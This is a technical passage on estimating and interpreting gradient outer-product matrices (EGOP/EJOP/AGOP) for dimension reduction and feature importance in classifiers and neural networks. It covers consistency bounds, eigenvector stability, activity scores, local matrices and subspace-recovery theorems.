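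In 2014, Trivedi, Wang and colleagues, in *A Consistent Estimator of the Expected Gradient Outerproduct*, returned to the case where only data are available. Fitting a linear function around every point is slow, so they instead took differences of a fast estimate of the function. On one dataset this took 377 seconds rather than 1,651, with competitive accuracy.

They also tested whether weighting directions works better than weighting coordinates. They generated outputs from 50 inputs of very unequal importance, and in one version rotated the inputs at random afterwards. Weighting each coordinate by its average derivative worked well without the rotation but much worse with it. Weighting directions by the EGOP worked about equally well in both versions.

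### Estimating the EJOP from labelled data

Trivedi and Wang extended this estimator from one output to many classes. Trivedi (2018), in *Discriminative Learning of Similarity and Group Equivariant Representations*, differentiates the vector of class probabilities because the predicted label stays constant until it jumps, and so has no useful derivative. Given n labelled examples with d inputs and c classes, the procedure has four steps.

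1. Estimate the probability of class k at a point x by a weighted vote. Each training example within a distance h, the bandwidth, votes for its own class, and closer examples usually have more weight. If there are no examples within h, all n have equal weight. A softmax then converts the votes.
2. Estimate the derivative with respect to input j by a central difference with step t. Evaluate the probability at x + teⱼ and x − teⱼ, where eⱼ is a unit step along coordinate j, subtract, and divide by 2t.
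3. Set the derivative to zero if there are too few training examples around either of the shifted points.
4. Form JᵀJ from the estimated derivatives and average it over the training inputs.

All the classes share the same evaluations, so each point requires 2d of them. An image with 784 pixels therefore needs 1,568 evaluations, each involving a search for neighbours. The rule in the third step is much stricter in theory than in practice. With 784 inputs and 50,000 training examples, the formula requires about 18,000 examples within half a bandwidth of each shifted point. Trivedi and colleagues suggest requiring only some examples within a full bandwidth.

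Trivedi adds that the experiments divided the votes by a temperature before the softmax, a step the theory leaves out. A temperature below 1 would raise the 0.73 limit on two-class probabilities and could bring back some saturation.

### What the consistency theorem guarantees

An estimator is consistent if its error shrinks to zero as the sample grows. The theorem in Trivedi and Wang assumes that the class probabilities have continuous derivatives on the region containing the data and slightly beyond it, and that each class's gradient has length at most some number R. It also assumes that the data have a density that stays above a positive minimum throughout a bounded region. The data must therefore fill all d dimensions, which is unrealistic for images, where some pixels are almost always black.

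Let M̂ be the estimate. For large enough n, with probability at least 1 − 2δ, the largest factor by which M̂ − M stretches any vector is at most

sampling + c × length × (estimation + edge + curvature)

| Part | Expression | Source of the error |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | (6R²/√n)(√ln d + √ln(1/δ)) | Averaging over n inputs instead of the whole distribution |
| Length | 3R + ε + √d(hR + 1)/t | The greatest possible length of the true gradient plus the estimated one |
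| Estimation | (√d/t)√(A/(nhᵈ) + h²R²) | Random labels among the neighbours, and neighbours that lie some way from x |
| Edge | R(√(d ln(d/δ)/2n) + b) | Points with too few neighbours, or within t of the edge of the data |
| Curvature | ε | Changes in the true derivatives within a distance t |

A changes only logarithmically with n, b measures the share of the data near the edge, and b and ε go to zero as t does. The length appears because the error in an outer product is at most the error in the gradient times the length of the sum of the true and estimated gradients. Strictly, the sampling part should also have a factor of c, since the assumption limits each class's gradient separately, but this factor does not affect whether the sampling part shrinks.

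Trivedi and Wang conclude that the estimator is consistent if four conditions hold as n grows:

- t goes to zero;
- h goes to zero;
- h/t² goes to zero;
- (n/log n)hᵈt⁴ goes to infinity.

Choosing h proportional to 1/ln n and t proportional to h^(1/4) satisfies all four conditions. The step t must shrink so that the difference approximates a derivative, but it must shrink slowly because dividing by t magnifies any error in the estimated probabilities. The last two conditions contain t² and t⁴ because the length and estimation parts both involve dividing by t.

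This conclusion holds, but the printed bound does not quite support it. For a curved function, ε is roughly proportional to t, while the length part grows like 1/t, so their product stays about constant instead of going to zero. The length part is larger than it needs to be because it allows for estimated probabilities that are completely wrong at the worst point. The estimated gradient is never longer than R plus its own error. Applying this limit at each point bounds the error in the outer product by 2R times the average gradient error plus the average squared gradient error, and both terms go to zero under the same four conditions.

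Even a repaired bound is useless for images, because no real sample is large enough to make nhᵈ large. If the data lie in a region of width 1, a bandwidth of 0.9 covers most of it, yet with d = 784, hᵈ is about 10⁻³⁶. Baptista and colleagues replace the weighted vote with a random forest and prove that, for sufficiently smooth functions, the expected error falls at least as fast as n^(−3/(4d+12)). Even with only ten inputs, halving that bound requires about 165,000 times as much data.

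Each eigenvalue of M̂ differs from the corresponding eigenvalue of M by at most the error in M̂. The sine of the angle between the estimated and true relevant subspaces is at most that error divided by the smallest non-zero eigenvalue of M. For z = 2ab, the relevant subspace is a plane and that eigenvalue is 4, so an error of 0.4 tilts the plane by at most 6 degrees. The individual eigenvectors within the plane are arbitrary because their eigenvalues are equal.

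### Results as a distance measure

Trivedi and Wang used M̂ to improve nearest-neighbour classification, which gives a new example the most common class among the training examples closest to it. They replaced the ordinary squared distance between x and x′ with (x − x′)ᵀM̂(x − x′), so that differences count more along directions to which the class probabilities are sensitive. On MNIST, with seven neighbours, the error fell from 4.93% to 2.08%. Weighting the pixels individually with ReliefF, a method for scoring features, gave an error of 4.11%.

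The experiments also covered seven other datasets, including spoken letters (Isolet), handwritten digits (USPS) and four sets of object photographs. The table gives error rates in percent, averaged over ten runs. LMNN (large margin nearest neighbour) searches directly for the best distance measure.

| Dataset | Inputs | Ordinary distance | EJOP | LMNN | LMNN starting from EJOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
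| Isolet | 172 | 14.17 | 8.67 | 5.30 | 4.90 |
| USPS | 256 | 7.87 | 6.67 | 6.23 | 5.96 |
| Letters | 16 | 7.65 | 4.37 | 4.10 | 4.00 |
| DSLR | 800 | 84.85 | 35.01 | 29.65 | 26.13 |
| Amazon | 800 | 66.17 | 39.85 | 33.08 | 31.17 |
| Webcam | 800 | 61.43 | 23.71 | 19.78 | 19.50 |
| Caltech | 800 | 85.41 | 52.86 | 52.15 | 50.35 |

The EJOP did better than the ordinary distance on every dataset, and by a wide margin on the photographs, which had at most 550 training examples. LMNN did better still. Starting LMNN from the EJOP improved it slightly each time, but never by more than one standard deviation across runs.

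These results are good evidence that M̂ gives more weight to useful directions. They are weaker evidence about any particular eigenvector, since a distance measure can improve even if its directions are only roughly right.

Trivedi and Wang's aim also differs from that of interpretability. They were estimating the unknown true class probabilities, so their matrix is meant to describe the data. Someone explaining a network already has the function and can differentiate it exactly, so the resulting matrix describes the network and not necessarily the data. Exact gradients remove the estimation, edge and curvature errors, leaving only the sampling error. As Baptista and colleagues point out, direct access to gradients reduces the task to the much easier one of estimating a covariance matrix. The sampling error falls as 1/√n whatever the dimension, so using four times as many inputs halves it.

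### Using logits for categorical labels

Quach and Li estimate logits rather than probabilities. Around each data point, they fit a multinomial logistic regression that gives nearby points the most weight. The regression models each class's logit, relative to a baseline class, as a linear function of the inputs. Its slopes form a matrix with one column for each class except the baseline, and averaging the outer products of these matrices gives an estimate of M. The estimate uses only differences between logits, and choosing another baseline changes its eigenvalues but not its range.

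The older method of Xia and colleagues expects a numerical output, so applying it directly to classes means treating the class labels as numbers and differentiating them. In the simulation with three classes, this gave a distance of 1.42 from the true plane, versus 0.34 for the logit method. On 16 × 16 images of handwritten digits, Quach and Li reduced the 256 pixels to nine directions and trained a standard classifier on these. Its error rate was 11.9% with their directions, 49.6% with those from the older method and 17.0% with those from sliced inverse regression.

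The logit method does not always do better. On spoken letters, with five directions, its error rate was 50.8%, against 25.8% for sliced inverse regression, though with 25 directions it was ahead, at 6.3% against 9.2%. In the simulation, directional regression, which also uses no derivatives, came slightly closer to the true plane, at 0.23. Sensitivity is therefore not always the best way to find the directions that separate classes. This matters less when explaining a network, because the aim there is to measure the sensitivity of its outputs.

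### Computing the matrix for a network

Central differences would be very slow for a large network, since a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 input numbers and would need 301,056 evaluations. Automatic differentiation applies the chain rule to each operation in the network and is exact up to rounding. Its basic step here is the vector-Jacobian product uᵀJ, where u has one number per output. Backpropagation computes this product without forming J, in the time of a few network evaluations, however many inputs there are. Setting u to 1 for one output and 0 for the others gives that output's row of J, so the full Jacobian for ten logits takes ten products per image.

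Storing M is the next difficulty. With 150,528 rows and columns and four bytes per entry, it takes about 91 GB. A smaller matrix contains the same information:

1. Draw n inputs, and switch the network to evaluation mode, so that its outputs involve no randomness and do not depend on the other images in the batch.
2. Compute all c rows of J at each input.
3. Divide every row by √n and stack them into a matrix G, which has nc rows and d columns. The sample version of M is then GᵀG.
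4. Compute the Gram matrix K = GGᵀ, whose entries are the dot products between pairs of rows, and find its eigenvalues λ and eigenvectors w.
5. For each non-zero λ, compute v = Gᵀw/√λ, which is a unit eigenvector of GᵀG with the same eigenvalue.

The last step works because GᵀG(Gᵀw) = Gᵀ(GGᵀw) = λGᵀw, and the squared length of Gᵀw is wᵀGGᵀw = λ. Constantine and colleagues use an equivalent calculation, the singular value decomposition of the stacked gradients.

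For example, z = 2ab has gradients (2, 2, 0) and (−2, 2, 0) at the two inputs where (a, b) is (1, 1) and (1, −1). Dividing the gradients by √2 and taking their dot products gives K = diag(4, 4). The eigenvector w = (1, 0) converts to v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, which lies in the plane of a and b, the only inputs z depends on.

For 1,000 images and ten classes, K has 10,000 rows and takes 0.4 GB. G takes about 6 GB, but one can process it in blocks of columns and sum their contributions to K. When d is smaller than nc, accumulating M directly is easier. For MNIST, M takes about 2.5 MB.

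Computing every row of J is slow when there are 1,000 classes. One can instead draw a random vector u, with independent entries of +1 or −1, and use the outer product of Jᵀu with itself, whose average over draws is JᵀJ. Similarly, for the input Fisher information, one can draw a class from the network's predicted probabilities and use the outer product of the input gradient of its log-probability with itself. Both methods need only one vector-Jacobian product per draw, but they add noise, so they require more draws or more images.

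The choice of images affects M because M is an average over a particular population. If the variance of a were 9 instead of 1 in the example z = 2ab, M would be diag(4, 36, 0). The range of M would be the same, but b would be the leading direction because the derivative of z with respect to b is 2a. Similarly, a sample of mostly dog images gives the directions that matter for dogs.

*Computing active subspaces with Monte Carlo* (2014) uses random matrix theory to derive a rule of thumb for how many images to use. To estimate the first k eigenvalues, it uses a number of gradients proportional to k times the logarithm of d, with multipliers of 2 and 10 in its examples. For ten eigenvalues and d = 150,528 inputs, this gives about 240 to 1,200 gradients. The subspace is harder to estimate than the eigenvalues when the gap between the last eigenvalue kept and the next is small.

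The sample also limits the number of nonzero eigenvalues, to at most 10,000 for 1,000 images and ten logits. Centring the logits lowers this limit to 9,000, because the ten Jacobian rows for each image then sum to zero. At least 140,528 of the 150,528 eigenvalues are therefore zero whatever the network has learned, so a zero eigenvalue does not show that the network ignores the corresponding direction.

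## Reading the spectrum and scoring features from it

The spectrum of M is its list of eigenvalues, λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … ≥ λ_d, with eigenvectors v₁, …, v_d. Each eigenvalue is the mean squared directional derivative along its eigenvector. For example, if M is computed for a logit difference and λ₁ = 25, a small step of length s along v₁ changes the logit difference by a root-mean-square amount of about 5s. The eigenvalues add up to the trace of M, which is the average squared length of the gradient, so an eigenvalue divided by the trace is the share of the network's total sensitivity that lies along its eigenvector.

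### Choosing how many directions to keep

If a classifier fitted the multi-index model exactly, all eigenvalues after the first r would be zero. In practice they often shrink without reaching zero, so one needs a rule for how many directions to keep. *Global sensitivity metrics from active subspaces* (Constantine and Diaz, 2015) recommends keeping those before the largest gap between consecutive eigenvalues. Another common rule is to keep enough directions for their eigenvalues to sum to a fixed share of the trace, such as the 90% used in *Global Activity Scores* (Yue and Ökten, 2025).

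The two rules can give very different numbers of directions. Suppose 100 eigenvalues consist of a 10, a 9 and 98 values of 0.1. The largest gap comes after the second eigenvalue, so the gap rule keeps two directions. Those two hold only 66% of the trace, and reaching 90% takes 72 directions. With many inputs, a long tail of tiny eigenvalues can hold enough of the trace to largely determine how many directions the share rule keeps.

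Errors in the derivatives can create such a tail. Yue and Ökten tested a function of ten inputs whose first direction holds about 93% of the trace, so the 90% rule keeps one direction. When they added random noise to the output with a standard deviation of 0.01, less than 0.2% of the output's standard deviation, the rule kept eight. They had estimated each derivative by dividing the change in output by a step of 0.001, which multiplies any error in the output by 1,000. Automatic differentiation avoids this problem, though its derivatives still reflect real roughness in the function.

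Neither rule shows whether training produced the directions, because a steep drop in the spectrum may come from the architecture. Tansley, Massart and Cartis (2025) note in *On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks* that a network without activation functions has the same Jacobian at every input. If such a network has ten logits, its M has at most ten non-zero eigenvalues, even if its weights are random.

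Two kinds of comparison network help to separate these causes. An untrained copy with random weights gives the spectrum that the architecture and inputs produce without learning. A copy trained on shuffled labels gives the spectrum produced by fitting labels unrelated to the inputs. It is best to make several copies of each kind, and to compare each eigenvalue's share of the trace because the logits of different networks can differ in scale. If the third eigenvalue has a larger share in the original network than in any of the copies, this is evidence that the real labels concentrated the network's sensitivity. A direction that fails this comparison may still affect the output.

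### How stable the directions are

Bootstrap resampling estimates how much the results depend on the sample of inputs. It draws n inputs with replacement from the original n, recomputes M and its eigenvectors, and repeats this a few hundred times. All the Jacobian rows from one input must stay together, because they are not independent observations. Constantine and Diaz use the bootstrap for individual eigenvector components, and warn that the signs must be aligned first because an eigenvector's sign is arbitrary.

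Principal angles measure how far apart two whole subspaces are. The first is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. Each later angle is defined the same way, but using only directions perpendicular to those already chosen in the same subspace. If the columns of V are k perpendicular unit vectors that span one subspace, and the columns of W are k such vectors for the other, the singular values of VᵀW are the cosines of the k angles. For example, if two planes share one direction and their directions perpendicular to it are 30 degrees apart, the principal angles are 0 and 30 degrees.

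For one network, the angles between subspaces computed from two halves of the data measure sampling error. Angles between the subspaces of networks trained from different random seeds measure how much the directions depend on the training run. If the first angles are small and the second are large, each matrix may describe its own network well, but the data did not determine a single set of directions. As a baseline, the squared cosines of the angles between two random k-dimensional subspaces of a d-dimensional input space average k/d, which is about 0.013 for ten directions among 784 pixels. Untrained copies of the network give a stricter baseline, because a shared architecture can also make subspaces overlap.

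A theorem that Chandler Davis and William Kahan published in 1970 explains why the gap matters for stability. Let M̂ be an estimate of M, let θ be the largest principal angle between their top k-dimensional eigenspaces, and let ‖M̂ − M‖ be the largest factor by which the error stretches any vector. Then

sin θ ≤ ‖M̂ − M‖ / (λₖ − λ̂ₖ₊₁)

where λ̂ₖ₊₁ is an eigenvalue of M̂ and the denominator is positive. In words, the subspace can tilt by at most the error in the matrix divided by the gap between the last eigenvalue kept and the first one dropped. An eigenvalue moves by at most the size of the error, so the bound 2‖M̂ − M‖ / (λₖ − λₖ₊₁), which uses only the true eigenvalues, also holds. With an error of 0.4 and eigenvalues of 4 and 1 on either side of the cut, this allows a tilt of at most 15 degrees. If the eigenvalues are 4 and 3.5, it allows any tilt at all.

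Guarantees of this kind can require very large samples. Suppose there are 784 input dimensions and one output, no gradient is longer than R, and the gap is a tenth of R². The bound above and the sampling part of Trivedi and Wang's bound together then require about 27 million sampled inputs to guarantee a tilt below 6 degrees with 95% confidence. This is a worst-case figure, so the bootstrap is usually more informative.

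As with z = 2ab, two equal eigenvalues identify a plane but no axes within it. Constantine and Diaz give the example (x₁² + x₂²)/2, with both inputs uniform between −1 and 1. Its matrix is diag(1/3, 1/3), which scales every vector by 1/3, so every direction is an eigenvector. Software will still return two axes. If it returns the coordinate axes, an off-diagonal error of only 0.001 would turn them by 45 degrees. The plane itself is more stable. If the function had a third input that it ignored, the gap between the plane's eigenvalues and that input's would be 1/3, and an error of 0.001 would tilt the plane by less than half a degree. Accordingly, Zhu and colleagues prove a guarantee that covers an eigenspace as a whole.

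Eigenvectors need not match the parts a network combines to produce its output, even when their eigenvalues are well separated. Tansley and colleagues consider the sum of max(x₁, 0) and max(x₂, 0), with inputs equally likely to fall in each quadrant. M then has the rows (0.5, 0.25) and (0.25, 0.5), and its eigenvectors are the diagonals (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2, with eigenvalues of 0.75 and 0.25. On average, the output responds most when both inputs rise together, although each term uses only one input.

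### What dropping directions costs

Suppose that one keeps the first k eigenvectors. Let y be the coordinates of the input along these and z the coordinates along the rest. The best approximation to f that uses only y is F(y) = E[f | y], the average of f over inputs with the same y. Constantine and colleagues bound its mean squared error:

E[(f − F)²] ≤ C(λₖ₊₁ + … + λ_d)

The proof uses the Poincaré inequality, Var(g) ≤ C E[‖∇g‖²], which bounds the variance of a function g by a constant C times its average squared gradient norm. Intuitively, a function with gentle slopes stays close to its mean. The constant depends on the input distribution. For standard normal inputs it is 1, and linear functions attain equality, since az has variance a² and squared slope a². The error bound then follows in four steps.

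1. Fix y, so that f varies only with z. Its mean is F(y), and its mean squared error around F(y) is its variance.
2. By the Poincaré inequality, this variance is at most C times the average squared length of the gradient with respect to z.
3. Average both sides over y.
4. The average squared derivative along each dropped eigenvector is its eigenvalue, so the right-hand side becomes C(λₖ₊₁ + … + λ_d).

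For example, suppose f is a logit difference, C = 1 and the dropped eigenvalues add up to 0.04. The mean squared error is then at most 0.04, so the error can reach 2 in size on at most 0.04/2² = 1% of inputs. Where the logit difference is 2 or more in size, the approximation can change the decision only if the error is at least 2, so these changes affect at most 1% of all inputs.

Errors in the eigenvectors weaken the bound, because the dropped directions then contain a little of the important ones. If the matrix of eigenvectors is wrong by at most ε, Constantine and colleagues replace D, the sum of the dropped eigenvalues, with (ε√K + √D)², where K is the sum of the kept ones. With K = 100, D = 1 and ε = 0.1, the bound rises from C to 4C.

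The constant C can depend on the directions kept, although Constantine and colleagues stated that it depends only on the input distribution and its domain. *Generalized bounds for active subspaces* (Teixeira Parente, Wallin and Wohlmuth, 2019) points out that step 2 uses the distribution of z given y, which changes with those directions. This causes no trouble for normal inputs, where C is the largest eigenvalue of their covariance matrix. But suppose there are two independent exponential inputs and we keep the direction in which both rise together. Given y, the dropped coordinate is uniform between −y and y, so its variance is y²/3, and no single constant works because y has no upper limit. For functions with bounded gradients, the paper proves a weaker bound in which the sum of dropped eigenvalues is raised to a power below 1.

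Clustered classes raise a similar problem, even when the clusters are not completely separate. Suppose half the inputs are normal with mean −4 and half are normal with mean 4, both with variance 1. Let the output equal the input between −1 and 1 and stay constant on either side. The output's variance is about 1, but its average squared derivative is only 0.00135, so C must be at least 740. Dropping a direction with a tiny eigenvalue could therefore remove the difference between two classes. A safer check is to fit a flexible regression of the output on y alone and measure its error on new inputs. No regression on y has a lower average error than F, so the measured error is, apart from sampling error, an upper limit on the true error from keeping only y.

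### Why a large eigenvalue guarantees little

The bound runs one way only. With a moderate constant, a small eigenvalue guarantees a small effect, but a large one may come from a fine ripple that is steep without moving the output far. Variance-based measures avoid this problem by looking at how far the output moves. The total Sobol index of an input is the share of the output's variance that remains, on average, after fixing all the other inputs. For independent inputs, applying the Poincaré inequality to one input at a time gives

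Tᵢ ≤ C Mᵢᵢ / Var(f)

where Tᵢ is the total index of input i and Mᵢᵢ is its mean squared derivative. For inputs uniform between 0 and 1, C is 1/π².

Yue and Ökten discuss a counterexample by Sobol and Kucherenko in which the two measures disagree. The function is u₁ + u₂ + u₃ + u₄ + 50u₁u₂⁵, where uᵢ is input i minus 1/2 and each of the four inputs is uniform between 0 and 1.

| Input | Total Sobol index | Mean squared derivative | Upper bound on the index |
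|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.289 | 1.22 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 0.289 | 3.26 | 0.94 |
| 3 and 4 (each) | 0.237 | 1.00 | 0.29 |

The first two inputs account for the same amount of variance, but the second has a much larger mean squared derivative because u₂⁵ is steep near the ends of its range. Yue and Ökten replace derivatives with differences between randomly chosen values of an input. This narrows the disagreement with the variance shares, but the second input still scores higher than the first.

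Rescaling derivative scores to add up to 1 can also make an important input look negligible. In a simulated power system with 14 inputs, Yue and Ökten found that node 4 had the second-largest Sobol index, 0.22, but a rescaled derivative score of at most 0.00003. The Poincaré bound still holds for the raw scores, but it doesn't constrain one input's score relative to another's.

### From directions to feature scores

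The simplest feature score is the diagonal entry Mᵢᵢ. An alternative is the activity score that Constantine and Diaz propose, which uses only the first k directions:

αᵢ(k) = λ₁v₁ᵢ² + … + λₖvₖᵢ²

Here vⱼᵢ is the weight of feature i in eigenvector j. With k = d, the activity score equals the diagonal entry, and using fewer directions never increases it. Both scores measure sensitivity over a whole dataset, not a feature's contribution to a particular decision.

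Activity scores are useful when the dropped directions are mostly noise, but they can lose real effects. Constantine and Diaz scored the seven inputs of a formula for a piston's cycle time. The spring's stiffness has a slightly higher Sobol index than the piston's weight (0.067 against 0.051) and a higher diagonal entry (0.0040 against 0.0032), but a lower activity score when only one direction is kept (0.0007 against 0.0018). The distortion can be worse when eigenvalues are tied. For (x₁² + x₂²)/2, keeping one direction can give two equally important inputs scores of 1/3 and 0. Constantine and Diaz do not claim that activity scores are better than the diagonal, and the diagonal is simpler to compute, so it is a reasonable default.

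Both scores discard how features act together. Suppose a logit difference is half the sum of 100 independent standard normal pixels. Its one relevant direction gives each pixel a weight of 1/10, and the eigenvalue is 25, so each pixel scores 25/100 = 0.25. If we add another such pixel with a coefficient of 1, it scores 1 and ranks first, although the other 100 pixels together account for 25 times as much variance.

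The scores cannot even show that the 100 pixels work as a group. The function (x₁² + … + x₁₀₀²)/4 also gives every pixel a score of 0.25, but its matrix is 0.25 times the identity, so every eigenvalue is 0.25. Changing the sign of half the coefficients in the original sum also leaves the scores unchanged, although the function then measures a contrast between two halves of the image instead of overall brightness. The matrices M of these three functions differ only in their off-diagonal entries. The leading eigenvectors are therefore worth showing as images next to the scores. To test a suspected group, one can choose a unit vector v that changes the group's pixels together and compute vᵀMv.

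### When one matrix hides regional differences

Averaging over all the data can also hide the fact that a network applies different rules to different inputs. The function max(a, b) responds only to a when a is larger and only to b when b is larger. If a and b are independent and standard normal, its matrix M is diag(½, ½). The function (a² + b²)/√8 has the same matrix, but it is sensitive to both a and b at almost every input. Averaging separately over the inputs with a > b and those with b > a distinguishes the two functions, because max(a, b) then gives diag(1, 0) and diag(0, 1), each with a single relevant direction.

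Romor, Tezzele and Rozza (2021), in *A local approach to parameter space reduction for regression and classification tasks*, show that splitting the data into regions never increases the sum of dropped eigenvalues, if each region is weighted by its share of the data. This is because each region can use its own best directions, which drop no more than the global ones would. For max(a, b) with one direction kept, the sum falls from ½ to 0. But the sum only bounds the error, and the paper gives a function for which splitting increases the error.

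*xRFM* (Beaglehole, Radhakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) builds local matrices into a prediction method for tabular data. It uses kernel machines, which predict from weighted similarities to the training examples. The method has four steps.

1. Fit a preliminary model to a random subsample and compute its AGOP.
2. Project the data onto the top eigenvector and split them at the median, which gives two equal halves.
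3. Repeat within each half until every group, or leaf, is small enough, typically at most 60,000 examples.
4. Train a separate model in each leaf, using its own AGOP to rescale the inputs. Validation data decide whether to use the full matrix or only its diagonal.

The diagonal is often a sensible choice for tables, because each column has its own meaning. In a synthetic test, the output depended on features 1, 3 and 5 when feature 0 was positive, and on features 9, 11 and 13 otherwise. A single global model would mark all seven features as relevant. xRFM split the data on feature 0 and then found the right three features in each leaf.

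This worked because feature 0 dominated the first eigenvector, but the direction that usefully divides the inputs need not do so. For max(a, b), the eigenvalues are tied, so the first split could go in any direction, but only a split along a − b separates the two rules cleanly. To explain an existing network, one can instead average its Jacobians within each predicted class or any other group of interest.

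On the TALENT benchmark, xRFM had the best overall accuracy on 100 regression datasets, against 31 other methods, and came third on 200 classification datasets. This is evidence that xRFM predicts well, but it does not test whether it reports the right features. Beaglehole and colleagues mostly judge the features by whether they seem plausible. In a model of taxi tips, for instance, pickup location was important in one leaf and less so in another. Raising the fare code and raising a transit tax had opposite effects in one leaf but not in two others. Beaglehole and colleagues leave a comparison with Shapley values and other importance scores to future work.

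Such differences between leaves can come from training as well as from the data, because each leaf has its own model. Each local matrix also averages over fewer examples, which makes its eigenvectors less certain. Before interpreting a difference as a change of rule, one should check that the angle between the two leaves' subspaces is larger than the angles found within each leaf, both between bootstrap samples and between repeated fits.

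## Whether a fitted model's gradients recover the true directions

A subspace that stays the same across bootstrap samples and repeated fits is a stable property of the fitted models, but the labels may still depend on other directions. By the chain rule, a function's gradients lie in the subspace of input directions that the function depends on. The gradients of the fitted model f̂ are therefore confined to the subspace for f̂, which may differ from the subspace for f*, the unknown function behind the labels.

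A fitted model can predict accurately even when its gradients miss the true directions. Tansley and colleagues give the example f* = cos(n²x₁)/n + x₂, with f̂ = x₂ as the fitted model. For n = 10, the model's error is never more than 0.1. But if x₁ is uniform between −π and π, the mean squared derivative of f* is 50 along x₁ and 1 along x₂, so the model does not depend on the leading direction. A model can also have the right gradients and predict badly, since adding a large constant to f* leaves every gradient unchanged. Recovering the directions therefore requires guarantees separate from those on prediction error.

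### Recovery before accurate prediction

Zhu and colleagues prove that finding the directions can take far less data than predicting well. They study kernel ridge regression, a kernel machine that penalises complicated fits. Its kernel depends only on the dot product of two inputs, so the method treats all directions alike before it is fitted to labels. Each input x has d independent coordinates, each +1 or −1 with equal probability. The output is h(Ux) plus noise, where h is a polynomial and the number r of relevant directions stays fixed as d grows.

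On such inputs, xᵢ² = 1, so every polynomial reduces to a weighted sum of products of distinct inputs. The degree of a product is the number of inputs in it. With d = 100, there are 100 products of degree 1, 4,950 of degree 2 and about 3.9 million of degree 4. Learning all their coefficients takes roughly as many examples as there are products. With n = d^(p+δ) examples, where δ is between 0 and 1, kernel ridge regression therefore learns the part of f* up to degree p and almost nothing beyond it.

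The theorem requires g, the part of h up to degree p that the model can learn, to depend on every relevant direction. Specifically, the smallest eigenvalue of the r × r matrix E[∇g∇gᵀ], where the expectation is over standard normal inputs, must stay above some positive number κ. This is the earlier non-degeneracy condition, applied only to g. If it holds, the top r eigenvectors of the AGOP span a subspace whose largest principal angle with the true one goes to zero as d grows, while the prediction error stays close to the variance of the part of h above degree p.

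One test function is z + (z⁴ − 6z² + 3)/√24, where z is a single weighted sum of the inputs. Its two terms have roughly equal variance. The linear term involves the only relevant direction, so p = 1 is enough, and n = d^1.5 gives 1,000 examples for d = 100. Learning the quartic term takes on the order of d⁴ examples, or 100 million. With 1,000 examples, the fitted function is therefore roughly z, which misses about half the variance. But the gradient of z is the row of U, which fully determines the subspace. Without the linear term, the theorem would require more than d⁴ examples, because nothing of lower degree would reveal the direction.

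The theorem also requires the subspace's coherence to grow more slowly than d^(1/2+δ/4). Coherence can be as high as d/r when the subspace concentrates on a few coordinates. Some limit is necessary. If z were the single coordinate x₁, for example, z² would equal 1 on every example, and we couldn't detect a z² term in h from any amount of data. If z spreads over many coordinates, z² varies and the term can be detected.

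Zhu and colleagues ran simulations with d = 100, Gaussian and Laplace kernels, and ten trials per setting. As the sample grew, the angle to the true subspace became small while the test error was still relatively large. The same happened with normal inputs, which the theorem doesn't cover, and with sparse directions that had about four non-zero weights each. The coherence of directions this sparse grows like d^0.7, which the theorem allows only when δ is above 0.8, so the coherence condition is probably stricter than necessary.

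The simulations matter because the theorem gives only a weak guarantee at realistic values of d. Its main error terms shrink like d^(−δ/2) and d^(−(1−δ)/2), so the best choice, δ = 1/2, gives d^(−1/4), which is 0.32 for d = 100 before any constants. The theorem also assumes independent inputs, a numerical output and noise that does not depend on the input. Image classification does not meet these assumptions, because neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated, the output is a class label, and the label noise is largest near the decision boundary.

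### When the true subspace's share vanishes

A result published a few months later seems to contradict this one. In *Deep Learning as Neural Low-Degree Filtering*, Dandi, Vilucchio and colleagues (2026) prove that the share of the matrix's trace that lies in the true subspace goes to zero as d grows, when the number of examples is of order d^(2−δ) or less for any fixed δ > 0. They too study kernel ridge regression, but with independent standard normal inputs, a purely quadratic kernel, and a purely quadratic target that depends on a fixed number of directions.

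For example, suppose the output is (x₁² − 1)/√2, with d = 1,000 and n = d^1.5, or about 31,600 examples. The fitted function has about 500,000 quadratic coefficients. On a common scale, the coefficient on x₁² − 1 has a squared size of about 1, while the squared errors across all the coefficients sum to about 500,000/31,600, or 16. The true direction therefore accounts for roughly 1/17 of the trace, or 6%.

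No sample size satisfies the conditions of both theorems. A purely quadratic target has no linear part, so Zhu and colleagues' condition first holds at p = 2, which requires d^(2+δ) examples. The theorems also measure different things.

| | Recovery theorem | Vanishing-share theorem |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | +1 or −1 | Standard normal |
| Target | Polynomial whose part up to degree p involves every relevant direction | Purely quadratic |
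| Examples | d^(p+δ), so d^(2+δ) for a quadratic target | At most of order d^(2−δ) |
| Gradients averaged over | The training inputs | Fresh inputs |
| Quantity measured | Angle between the leading eigenvectors and the true subspace | Share of the trace in the true subspace |

The leading eigenvectors can be right even when they account for a small share of the total. If the noise in the example were spread evenly over the other 999 directions, each would have an eigenvalue only 0.016 times that of the true direction. The gap rule would then keep only the true direction, while the 90% rule would also keep about 890 noise directions.

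Dandi and colleagues use this difference in their own method. They average yxxᵀ over the training examples, where y is the output, and keep only the leading eigenvectors. For the quadratic target, these recover the subspace once n is large compared with d log d. When d = 1,000, d log d is about 6,900, while d² is one million. Apart from scale and a multiple of the identity, the averaged matrix is also the main term in the fitted predictor's coefficients, so the predictor contains the right directions well before they dominate its trace. But the proof bounds only the total size of the remaining terms, which is not enough to guarantee that the AGOP's own leading eigenvectors are correct in this range.

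### What the first layer of a network recovers

Neither theorem covers neural networks, which can adapt to the relevant directions during training. A network computes f(x) = s(Wx), where W is the first layer's weight matrix and s is the rest of the network. As with h(Ux), every gradient therefore lies in the span of W's rows. If those rows span only the true subspace, the AGOP cannot contain any direction outside it.

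Xu and Yu (2025), in *Neural Networks Perform Sufficient Dimension Reduction*, study networks whose first layer reduces the input to r numbers and feeds them to a ReLU network. As the network's size grows without limit, the first layer of the network with the smallest expected squared error spans exactly the relevant subspace. The span of the first layer that minimizes training error converges to the same subspace as the sample grows. The main assumption is that every wrong subspace leaves part of f* unexplained. The theorem applies to the best possible fit, which gradient descent may not find.

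Their simulations used trained networks and measured the distance between the estimated and true subspaces. For a discontinuous function of three directions with 1,000 examples, the network's distance averaged 0.075, compared with 0.554 for the best of five classical methods. The network did much worse on log(x₁ + x₁x₂) with 200 examples and a noise standard deviation of 0.5, where its distance was 1.197, compared with 0.367 for sliced average variance estimation, a classical method that uses no derivatives.

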